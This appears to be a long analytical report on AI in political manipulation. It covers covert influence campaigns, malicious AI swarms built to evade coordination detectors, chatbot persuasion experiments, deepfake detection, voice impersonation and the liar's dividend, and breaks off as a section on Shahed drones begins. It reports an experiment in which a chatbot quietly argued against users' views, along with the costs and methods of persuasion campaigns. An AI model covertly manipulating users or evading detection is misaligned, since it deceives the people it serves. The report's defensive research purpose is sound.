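Finding fake accounts helps only if someone removes them, and a better AI model can't make up for a platform that leaves them up. Researchers who followed Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that uses free AI tools, said that Bluesky had suspended 65% of the campaign's fake accounts while X had done very little (RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*). A better model also can't make up for the US government's cuts to the offices at CISA, the FBI and the State Department that exchanged information about foreign campaigns with companies (Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025)).

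Removal isn't permanent either. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly, its operators quickly set up several similar sites. They could replace the articles at almost no cost, but they had to find new readers.

### AI swarms

Most tools for finding coordinated accounts look for behavior too similar to be a coincidence, such as identical posts or posts at the same moment. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025, published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that AI agents could avoid such similarities. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

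Each agent could have its own slang, photograph and daily routine, and could join a community months before mentioning politics. Thousands of agents could then make a fringe opinion look like the majority view, and people often adjust their opinions to what they think others believe. Readers may not notice that the agents are AI. Schroeder and colleagues cite research in which people rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by humans.

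A swarm still has weaknesses. Its lasting identities build up long records that make text detection easier, and its agents have to push in the same direction at some point. But members of a real protest movement also push in the same direction, and an attacker could train a swarm to imitate them. Schroeder and colleagues don't expect any defense to be foolproof, so they aim to make manipulation harder. They want platforms to monitor constantly for coordination, submit to public audits and test their detectors on simulated swarms. A stronger model might help with the simulations, but only the platforms have all the data on real accounts, and they can earn more advertising money when fake accounts raise engagement.

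They also suggest stronger proof that an account belongs to a real person. This would make thousands of fake identities much harder to maintain, whatever model wrote their posts. But millions of people have no identity documents, and dissidents need anonymity. If a usurper already controls the government, an identity system could help him find his critics.

In their October 2026 paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues found no clear evidence that anyone was running fully autonomous swarms at scale, and they expect people to keep directing campaigns with AI's help for now. They add that small open-weight models remain untested in real coordinated campaigns. The Chinese status reports suggest that some operators already use locally run models of some kind.

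### Attention is scarcer than text

Making text easier to produce may not help an attacker much, because propagandists already had plenty of it and readers can only read so much. One case came close to testing this. A Russian operator whom OpenAI banned had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and investigators found six of them on X under different accounts. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than whether AI had written the tweets.

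OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign's material spreads. Category 3 means activity on several platforms with some signs of a genuine audience, and Category 4 means the material reached mainstream media.

| Campaign, by date of OpenAI's 2026 report | Reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Defense of alleged cult leader in Argentina (February) | Pages with a few hundred followers; some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
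| Russian articles in Africa (February) | One page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| Russian promotion of the "International Burke Institute" (August) | Few views for most posts; Telegram channels with roughly 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| Iranian fake journalists (October) | Almost 100 articles placed | 4 |
| Russian front in Latin America (October) | False stories in news outlets, according to the operators | 5 |

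The August figures come from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) and Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. The October ratings come from Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

The higher-rated campaigns got their material into outlets that already had readers, and none earned its rating by flooding social media. The Latin American front, the first campaign that OpenAI has put in Category 5, relied heavily on people. It ran a fake research center whose local employees apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Much of what the center published seems to have been these employees' original research, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). An AI-text detector would have correctly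 classified that research as human-written. Some of the evidence that the campaign succeeded comes from operators' reports to their boss, and the operators had strong reason to exaggerate.

Reaching people doesn't necessarily change their votes. The Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. But on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and a 2023 study cited by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. That campaign predates generative AI, and an effect too small for researchers to detect could still decide a very close election. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. Daepp and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who make or fight AI propaganda in India and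 Taiwan, and concluded that deception was neither the main reason for using it nor its main effect. How much a message persuades its readers is a separate question, which experiments can answer more directly.

The argument from attention is weakest where an attacker doesn't need a mass audience. DC Weekly's thousands of rewritten articles only had to make the site look real to someone who arrived through the yacht story. Other sites may hardly need human readers. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites across 14 US states that researchers think is meant to influence chatbots' answers about political races. A chatbot can take in far more text than any voter, and an obscure local race may have little genuine coverage to compete with the fake articles.

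A small audience may also be enough if it includes people who pass news on to others. Only about 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, but they include many of the journalists, officials and religious leaders who inform everyone else, often by radio. Those listeners may never hear a correction posted online.

Harassment needs the smallest audience, because only the target has to read it. The Chinese operators reported dissidents' accounts to platforms for invented violations and impersonated US officials to intimidate critics. A usurper who wants to silence a journalist or election official can have thousands of fake accounts send that person abuse.

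## Political persuasion experiments: whether a stronger model persuades more

To measure how persuasive a model is, researchers ask people for their view on an issue, have some of them discuss it with a model that argues for one side, and then ask everyone again. The experiments so far suggest that a stronger model has only a modest advantage, so defenders with frontier models may not win most arguments against a usurper's chatbots running on downloadable ones. Whether people talk to a model at all seems to matter more than how strong the model is.

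### Size, training and instructions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement ended up 10 points higher than in the control group, not that a tenth of people changed sides.

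To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to build these models added about 1.8 points. Size made no reliable difference among models that companies had finished training themselves. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The newer version, at 11.8 points, also outscored GPT-4.5 (10.5) and xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), which were probably much larger. The researchers' trend line predicts that a model built with 100 times as much computing power as the frontier models of the time would score only 3.2 points higher.

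Personalization had an even smaller effect. Giving the model information about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, added 0.4 points. The model's instructions mattered more. Models told to offer plenty of facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told just to be as persuasive as they could.

The result most relevant to a usurper involves Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.6 points to the effect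 of the companies' own models, which the researchers estimated at 9.8 points without it.

However, the reward model that chose Llama's words was a version of GPT-4o, a much larger closed model. Someone who wanted to repeat this privately would need another capable model to do the choosing, which is probably easy to get now that open-weight models have improved so much. They would also need tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions had been measured before and after. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, paid about $2.39 per conversation on the same survey platform. At that price, 56,283 conversations would cost roughly $135,000.

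### More claims, and more false ones

The settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Combining the most persuasive settings gave an estimated persuasive effect of 15.9 points and produced 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

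False claims don't seem to persuade better than true ones. A large Llama model told to make things up said more false things but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness seems to depend on how many claims the model makes. People are also bad at noticing false claims. In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026) found almost no relation between the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly listeners felt that the speaker had made things up.

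This makes a weaker model less of a handicap for an attacker. Among the models with identical conversational training, the smaller ones made more mistakes. A propagandist can tolerate mistakes that listeners don't notice, whereas an election office can't have its chatbot giving voters the wrong polling date.

### What the newer models add

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested messages from 24 models of very different sizes on 25,982 people. They found something close to a capability threshold for single messages, with the frontier models of the day barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. The larger models' small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, which any leading open-weight model can now do.

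In the *Science* study, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message, and it may give a better model more room to stand out. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from 2025 on two American policy issues. In its second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people who took its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. The margins of error were wide, but the order was the same on both issues. Grok 4 came last even though it had scored roughly twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on a difficult general exam a few months before, so general ability is a poor guide to persuasiveness.

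All the models in Chen, Kalla and Le's first experiment were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, which Claude models from 2024 and early 2025 had only matched. They attribute this to the models' growing capability. But the newer chatbots had different instructions and typically wrote more than twice as many words per conversation, so they may have done better partly because they said more. The advice to use facts didn't help every model, and it roughly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 points to 11.0.

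The 2026 experiments against human experts also suggest that the quantity of text matters, and open-weight models can write long answers quickly too. Frontier models moved opinions by about 14 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points after researching the issues in advance. The models wrote about 294 words per reply and answered within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their replies to match, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them.

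The most direct comparison of an open-weight model with a newer closed one is a pilot reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). A thousand people had a conversation about either universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, or an unrelated topic. DeepSeek V3.2, the open-weight model, moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and Claude Sonnet 5 moved them by 0.82. DeepSeek thus had about 69% of Claude's effect. With so few people, the true ratio could be quite different, and if the pilot used the same settings as the main study, Claude was allowed to reason before answering and DeepSeek wasn't. Still, the pilot gives no sign that persuasion requires a model more capable than DeepSeek.

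### What 10,000 votes would cost

Suppose an attacker wants to add 10,000 votes for a ballot measure. Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that a conversation raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. If the conversations take place a month before the vote and people's votes match the support they report, the attacker needs about 10,000 / 0.05 = 200,000 conversations.

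The same team tested how hard it is to get people to talk to a chatbot. They advertised on Meta's platforms and offered $1 to anyone who would. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (about one in 113) wrote at least two messages. Each of those conversations cost about $3.70, including advertising, gift cards and computing.

The table applies these figures to four cases. The second assumes a model with 69% of the effect, like DeepSeek in the pilot. The last assumes that the effect fades as it did in the experiments with debaters, where it fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

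| Case | Points left at the vote | Conversations | Cost | People who must see the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote a month later | 5 | 200,000 | $740,000 | 23 million |
| Vote a month later, weaker model | 3.4 | 290,000 | $1.1 million | 33 million |
| Vote right after the conversation | 13 | 77,000 | $280,000 | 9 million |
| Vote five to ten months later | 1.9 | 520,000 | $1.9 million | 59 million |

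The weaker model makes the campaign about 45% more expensive, which a usurper with wealthy backers could easily afford. Finding enough people is harder, because many countries don't have 33 million adults and an advertising campaign that large would be hard to hide from opponents. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 57,000 votes at most. They also suspect that a university's name on the advertisement made people more willing to respond.

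The calculation probably makes the chatbot look more effective than it would be. It assumes that people who answer an advertisement are as easy to persuade as paid survey participants, and that changing someone's choice of president is as easy as changing their view on a little-discussed policy. The comparison with ordinary advertising is also unreliable. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated that a vote costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements, but they assumed that advertisements keep only 1% of their measured effect in real life and that chatbots keep all of it. The median expert they surveyed expected advertisements to keep 14%, which would lower the cost of advertising to about $7 a vote.

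### Using AI to correct false beliefs

Defenders can use the same kind of conversation to correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published two experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and an AI model answered with evidence against it. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, which are unusually large effects for this kind of research. The average effect across nine trials is 0.45, according to a running review that Velez and colleagues cite.

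The same three researchers later tried to find out why it works by removing one possible cause at a time (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026, *Just the Facts*). The effect persisted when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or replaced it with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without facts or arguments. They used GPT-4 in one experiment and the much newer GPT-5.2 in the other, but the participants and procedures also differed, so the results don't show whether the newer model was more persuasive. If the effect comes mainly from facts, a lagging model that can supply them from its training or look them up should persuade nearly as well.

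A usurper's lies are likely to concern events that are only hours or days old, when there is little evidence to look up. Encouragingly, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports that conversations of about seven minutes reduced belief in conspiracy theories about events still in the news, possibly because people did not yet hold those beliefs firmly.

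Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that GPT-4o was about as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at correcting them. They recruited people who were unsure about a theory. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised their belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version, with OpenAI's safeguards, had similar effects in both directions.

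Telling the model to use only accurate information cut its power to promote a conspiracy theory to 4.6 points and left its power to debunk one almost unchanged, at 11.0. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. Defenders can therefore use only accurate information and lose little persuasive power, but neither safeguard restrains someone who runs an open-weight model privately.

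Corrections worked well even on people whom the AI had just misled. After a second conversation rebutted the false claims, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But these participants were still in the experiment, and the researchers had told them the first conversation was misleading. Outside an experiment, someone has to find the people who were misled and persuade them to have another conversation.

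Checking political claims is easier than getting people to read the results. In the *Science* study, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims. On a sample, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. So a model that is now well behind the frontier could check political claims in bulk.

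### Getting people to talk

The people who most need correcting may be the least likely to take part. All the participants in *Just the Facts* had signed up for paid surveys and had to describe their beliefs clearly enough to pass a writing check. Within that group, believers in conspiracy theories trusted AI about as much as everyone else. But the experiments can't show how AI would affect people who think AI companies are part of the conspiracy and would never join such a study.

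Velez and colleagues measured how hard recruitment is. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in three US states, offering to pay them to use a new chatbot. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Those who enrolled were more likely than registered voters in general to be Democrats and to have voted in recent elections.

The main part of their experiment tested the situation of a usurper who controlled a popular chatbot and so wouldn't have to recruit anyone. For eight weeks, a chatbot quietly argued against some users' views on basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of these users never saw the argument. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by about 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, though a broader measure showed a small real effect. A single openly persuasive conversation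 moved support by 21 points.

Pushing harder would be risky, because even this restrained version led users to rate the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to keep using it. Chatbots also get few chances to discuss politics. In the last week of September 2026, with the US midterm elections approaching, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

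A usurper might get further by talking to his own supporters, whom he can already reach. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, mostly among people who already agreed with the cause. The models tested were all frontier models, and their results were broadly similar. Instructing models to supply facts about the issue had changed opinions most, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Signing a petition takes a minute and carries no risk, so these results are weak evidence of whether a chatbot could get people to occupy a parliament building.

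## The fake French coup video: making deepfakes and exposing them

In December 2025 a video on Facebook showed a reporter standing in front of the Eiffel Tower at night, with police lights, an armed soldier and a crowd behind her. She said that a colonel was leading a coup in France and that President Emmanuel Macron might have lost power. The coup, the reporter and her channel, "Live 24", were all invented. The video was a deepfake, meaning AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that pass for recordings of real people or events.

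A 17-year-old in Burkina Faso made the video after learning to make AI videos from a course he found on YouTube. He told the news agency AFP that he wanted to earn money from advertising and that invented news brought him more traffic, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025). The video got more than 12 million views and earned him seven euros. AFP's account doesn't name the generator he used, so it isn't clear how close that generator was to the most advanced ones.

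He posted the video on TikTok on December 9 and on Facebook shortly afterward. On December 14 an African head of state wrote to Macron to ask what was happening in France. Macron's staff asked Facebook's owner, Meta, to remove the video, but Meta refused because the video didn't break the platform's rules. Nordstrom (2025) reports for France 24 that the video had 13 million views by December 16. On the morning of December 17 it was still online, with a small label warning that someone might have created or altered it digitally. The teenager deleted it himself a few hours later, after French journalists contacted him.

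Exposing the fake was easy. Live 24 didn't exist, and Macron was in Marseille on December 16, publicly complaining about the video. The earliest press reports listed in the OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Falsely Claims Coup in France, Causes International Alarm* (2025) date from that day, and by the next day Le Monde had found the video's maker. But most viewers had seen the video before these reports came out. A frontier model would hardly have helped Meta, because its label shows that it already suspected AI, and it left the video up because of its own rules.

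The known political effects were small. One foreign leader was alarmed, and Macron called for laws that would allow the removal of false content that endangers public safety and require platforms to verify who is behind each account. heise's *Fake news about coup* notes that here verification would probably have led to a minor in Africa. Burkina Faso's military government has used the technology more deliberately. AFP reports that its AI propaganda videos include fake clips of Beyoncé and Pope Leo XIV praising the country's leader. The teenager said he had no connection with the government's online propagandists.

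Such fakes have since become routine. EDMO (2026), a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, reported that AI-generated disinformation reached a record in December 2025. *Des scènes qui ne se sont jamais passées* (Boero, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Macron denounced AI images of protests in France as foreign manipulation. One fake clip, posted on October 20, showed a young protester crying for his mother after a court sentenced him. Italian fact-checkers at Facta exposed it the next day in *Questo video di un giovane francese che chiama la mamma* (2026).

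### Why detectors fail on new fakes

A forensic detector is usually a model trained on many recordings labeled real or fake. It looks for traces that generators leave. For example, many generators enlarge an image as they build it, which leaves regular patterns in the fine detail. Face-swapping software may also leave a faint seam where the new face meets the old head. The detector turns these traces into a score and, like a text detector, flags clips that score above a threshold.

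Each kind of generator leaves different traces, so a detector trained on one may miss the output of another. Platforms also compress files by discarding fine detail, which removes many of the traces. If the fakes in a detector's training data happened to be more compressed than the real recordings, the detector could also score well just by measuring compression. One detector in the survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) scored around 99% on standard laboratory collections but about 80% on fakes gathered from the internet.

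*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap on video, audio and images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. On the AUROC scale, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best of three freely available video detectors fell from 0.96 on older test data to 0.63 on this material. One audio detector fell from 1.00 to 0.43. The best commercial products classified 78% of videos, 89% of audio recordings and 82% of images correctly, while the researchers estimated that trained human analysts would get at least 90%. People had submitted many of these items because they couldn't tell whether they were real, so the detectors would probably have done better on ordinary posts.

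Those results are now out of date, and some of the gap turned out to be easy to close. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines For In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, raised the accuracy of one of the free image detectors to 81%, almost level with the best commercial product, by tuning its training better. Other detectors still did badly on newer fakes. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, made more than 500,000 deepfake images with modern methods and found that fewer than half of the detectors they tested scored above 0.60.

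Constant retraining improves deepfake detectors. BitMind, a company that sells deepfake detection, runs a competition in which some participants make fakes and others try to detect them, and uses the results to update its product. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports that successive versions raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.94 on videos from generators that an older version had not been trained on. Defenders can also train on the output of an open-weight generator but, as with text, not on the output of a version that the attacker has modified privately.

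The most demanding recent test of deepfake detectors used the kind of video that someone attempting a coup might want. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises. They gave the first frame of each to nine generators, four of them open, which produced 16,056 fake continuations. Seven traditional detectors had scored between 0.68 and 0.99 on older data. On the new clips, their average score ranged from 0.44 to 0.57 depending on the generator, which is close to guessing.

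Liang and colleagues also simulated what happens to a clip as people share it on social media. After this, AI models that other researchers had trained specifically to spot generated video caught only 1.4% of the fakes, down from 46.0%. An attacker doesn't have to do anything to get this benefit, because ordinary sharing damages the evidence that a clip is fake.

### Human viewers and general models

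People aren't reliable at spotting fakes either. The human reviewers in Liang and colleagues' study recognized 68.6% of the clips from open generators as fake, but only 52.9% of those from closed ones. For Seedance 2.0, a closed generator, the figure was 40.7%. So a usurper with a weaker generator is at a modest disadvantage. But they can make many clips and post only the most convincing, and reviewers who expect fakes are more suspicious than someone scrolling through Facebook.

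In *Synthetic Realities* (2025), Sarfraz, Karim and Kim showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-made clips without sound. They judged 60% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They recognized as AI-made only 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from written descriptions, and 49% of the real videos that an open model, Wan VACE, had extended beyond the original frame. This is weak evidence about which model is better, because there were only six clips of each kind and extending a real video is easier than inventing one. But it does suggest that an open model can fool people if it starts from real footage. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) found that people who overestimate their ability to spot AI video tend to be more willing to share it.

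The evidence so far is discouraging about whether large general models can notice fakes that people and specialized detectors miss. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 systems on 79 fake and 21 real images chosen to be difficult. Five of the results show how differently the systems behaved.

| System | Fakes caught | Real images called fake |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend (commercial detector) | 99% | 3 of 21 |
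| Google's Gemini | 52% | 1 of 21 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 0 of 21 |
| OpenAI's GPT | 23% | 2 of 21 |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 90% | 21 of 21 |

GLM-5.2 labeled almost everything fake, so its 90% score doesn't show that it can tell fake images from real ones. The closed general models rarely labeled a real image fake, but they missed about half of the fakes or more. The specialized product did far better. The test included only 21 real images, so the false alarm rates are very uncertain, and a system with no false alarms here could plausibly have a true rate above 10%. Still, training for the task seems to matter more than general ability.

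The results on video are similar. Liang and colleagues tested ten general models, and even the larger ones gave different answers depending on the wording of the question and the generator that made the clip. They then selected 633 fakes that all five of their reviewers had thought were real. These fakes tended to fool Gemini too. Its accuracy was about 55% on a test built around them, with real and fake clips weighted equally.

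### One fake in a thousand

Even a much better detector would struggle to screen a whole platform. Suppose that one clip in 1,000 is fake and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both real and fake clips. Out of a million clips, 1,000 are fake, and the detector flags 950 of them. It also flags 5% of the 999,000 real ones, which is 49,950. The share of flagged clips that are actually fake is

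950 / (950 + 49,950) ≈ 1.9%.

If the platform removed everything the detector flagged, it would delete more than 50 real clips for every fake. If people spent five minutes checking each flagged clip, every million uploads would take over 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's working time. For half of the flagged clips to be fake, the detector would have to catch the same number of fakes while wrongly flagging only about one real clip in 1,000.

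Real detectors can't yet do that on difficult material. When Miyachi and Uys set their product's threshold so that 1% of real videos triggered a false alarm, it caught only 24% of the fakes in the Deepfake-Eval-2024 collection. In a million clips containing 1,000 fakes, a detector with those rates would correctly flag 240 clips and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 2% of the flagged clips would be fake.

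The problem mostly disappears when someone checks a single famous clip. A flag from the 95% detector multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Odds of 1 to 999 rise only to 19 to 999, a probability of about 2%. But if journalists already have reason to doubt a clip and think it as likely to be fake as real, a flag raises the probability to 95%. They can also look for the original, call witnesses and check whether the channel exists, as they could with Live 24.

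A clean result can be much less informative than a flag. Suppose a clip has a 50% chance of being fake. If the detector that catches 24% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real clips flags it, that chance rises to 96%. If the detector doesn't flag it, the chance falls only to 43%. A government that waits for the detector's result before responding to a damaging fake may therefore learn little.

By the same reasoning, platforms could send a clip to human checkers only after it has, say, 100,000 views, which would leave far fewer clips to examine. The French video would have passed that mark long before it reached 12 million views, but someone would still have had to decide to remove it or label it prominently. In September 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, criticized Meta for reacting too slowly to two deepfakes. One used a realistic imitation of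 a Scottish politician's voice to attribute remarks about refugees to her. The board asked for better labels and faster moderation, according to Begeek's *Meta confronté à la montée des deepfakes à cause de l'IA* (2026).

### Watermarks and provenance records

Defenders can also look for a watermark, a signal that a generator deliberately adds to everything it makes. OpenAI's Sora 2 put a visible, moving mark on its videos, while Veo 3 adds an invisible one called SynthID. A clip with a generator's watermark very probably came from that generator, but a clip without that watermark could be a real recording, the output of another generator or a fake whose watermark someone has removed.

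Removing a visible watermark takes little skill. One fake video showed armed men storming what the caption called Spain's parliament. AAP's *Video of Spanish coup a case of AI imagination* reports that someone covered the Sora 2 marks with emojis in the copies on Facebook. Fact-checkers found an earlier copy on TikTok with the marks still showing. The watermark helped expose the fake only because the video's maker had used a commercial service and left an unaltered copy online.

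A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, stating where the file came from and how it was edited. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera or editing program computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed the file since, the fingerprint no longer matches. A valid record proves that whoever holds the key signed exactly this file, but not that the scene was genuine, since a person can stage an event or point a camera at a screen. The record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot or screen recording makes a new file without it.

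Neither method works if the maker of a fake refuses to use it. Someone who runs an open-weight generator on their own computer can switch off any step that adds a watermark and choose not to attach a record. A company can require both only on its own service. Deshmukh and colleagues also point out that these schemes depend on voluntary adoption and don't protect against generators that don't take part.

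Defenders gain much more from provenance records if they sign real recordings instead of trying to label every fake. Suppose a president's office signs every official address. To forge one, an attacker has to steal the key or break the cryptography, and a better video generator helps with neither. Of all the defenses against deepfakes, this one depends least on who has the better AI model. Defenders only have to protect the key and make sure viewers see whether the signature is valid, rather than keep up with every new generator.

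But it covers only recordings that people expect to carry a signature. The French video imitated a breaking news report, not an official address, and viewers who didn't check whether Live 24 existed would hardly have checked for a signature. Witnesses to a real coup may film it with phones that don't sign anything, and they may not want a record that helps soldiers find them. A usurper who has taken over the state broadcaster may also have its signing keys. As of July 2026, Deshmukh and colleagues still described an enormous volume of unmarked material in circulation. As long as most real recordings are unsigned, a missing signature is no reason for suspicion.

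### The false Marco Rubio

In mid-June 2025 someone set up an account on the messaging app Signal under the name of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. According to a State Department cable that the Washington Post reported in July, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, using AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style. At least two of them received voice messages. A US official told the Associated Press that the attempts had failed and weren't very sophisticated.

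The imitation didn't need to be perfect. In a study by Barrington, Cooper and Farid that Sarfraz and colleagues cite, people mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. Phone calls and voice messages also pose extra difficulties for detectors, on top of the usual ones. Even after Chandra and colleagues retrained audio detectors on recent material, accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower for languages other than English and 18 points lower when music was playing in the background.

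The better defense is to hang up and call back on a number that the official's office has used before. This takes a minute and works as well against a perfect imitation as against a poor one, so a stronger detector adds very little. To defeat the callback, the attacker has to take over the real phone line or account, and a stronger voice model doesn't help with that.

But people have to call back to check. Deshmukh and colleagues mention a case where impostors on a live video call cost a multinational company tens of millions of dollars. A usurper could also choose a moment when calling back is difficult. An army officer who gets an order at night, apparently from the defense minister, may find that the lines are down or nobody at the ministry answers. Officers can guard against this by agreeing on code words in advance and refusing to move troops on a single spoken order.

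### Dismissing real recordings as fake

Convincing deepfakes also help people who want to deny something real. A politician caught on tape can claim that the tape is AI-made. The advantage gained from such false claims is called the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments on it with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real political scandals and then saw invented responses from the politicians. When the reports were written, politicians won more support by falsely calling them misinformation than by saying nothing or apologizing. The same claim largely failed against video.

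That exception may not last. The experiments took place before today's video generators, when a video was still strong evidence that something had happened. In Sarfraz and colleagues' test, viewers called 36% of the real clips AI-generated, including about half of the real nature scenes. They knew some of the clips were fake, so they were probably more suspicious than usual. Voters who constantly hear about deepfakes may come to view political videos with similar suspicion.

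Unreliable detectors also give the liar some help. Suppose a politician's staff run a genuine recording through five detectors, each with a 5% false alarm rate. If the detectors' errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags the recording as fake is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. The staff can then publish that detector's result and leave out the others. Detectors often share training data and make some of the same mistakes, which lowers the figure, but testing costs almost nothing, so the staff can try more detectors.

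A signed original is good evidence against such a denial, but people who secretly record a politician taking a bribe will rarely have one, and those who do may not dare to come forward with it. Journalists can still look for other evidence, such as witnesses, phone records or a second recording from another angle, but this takes days, and the politician can deny the recording in a minute. Doubts can also spread without anyone lying. In Gabon, shortly before a coup attempt in January 2019, many people suspected that a genuine New Year's video of their president was a deepfake. A usurper doesn't need an AI model to dismiss a real recording as fake, because everyone knows such models exist.

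## Shahed drones in Ukraine and the 2026 Iran war: cheap attackers against air defense

The Shahed-136 is a one-way attack drone, a small propeller-driven aircraft that carries a warhead and crashes into its target. Iran designed it, and Russia now builds its own versions. Before launch, the crew enters the target's coordinates. An autopilot then steers the drone along a preset route, using satellite navigation and sensors that track its motion. It needs no pilot, runway or fuel for a return journey. Russia's first Shaheds flew at only about 185 km/h (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*).

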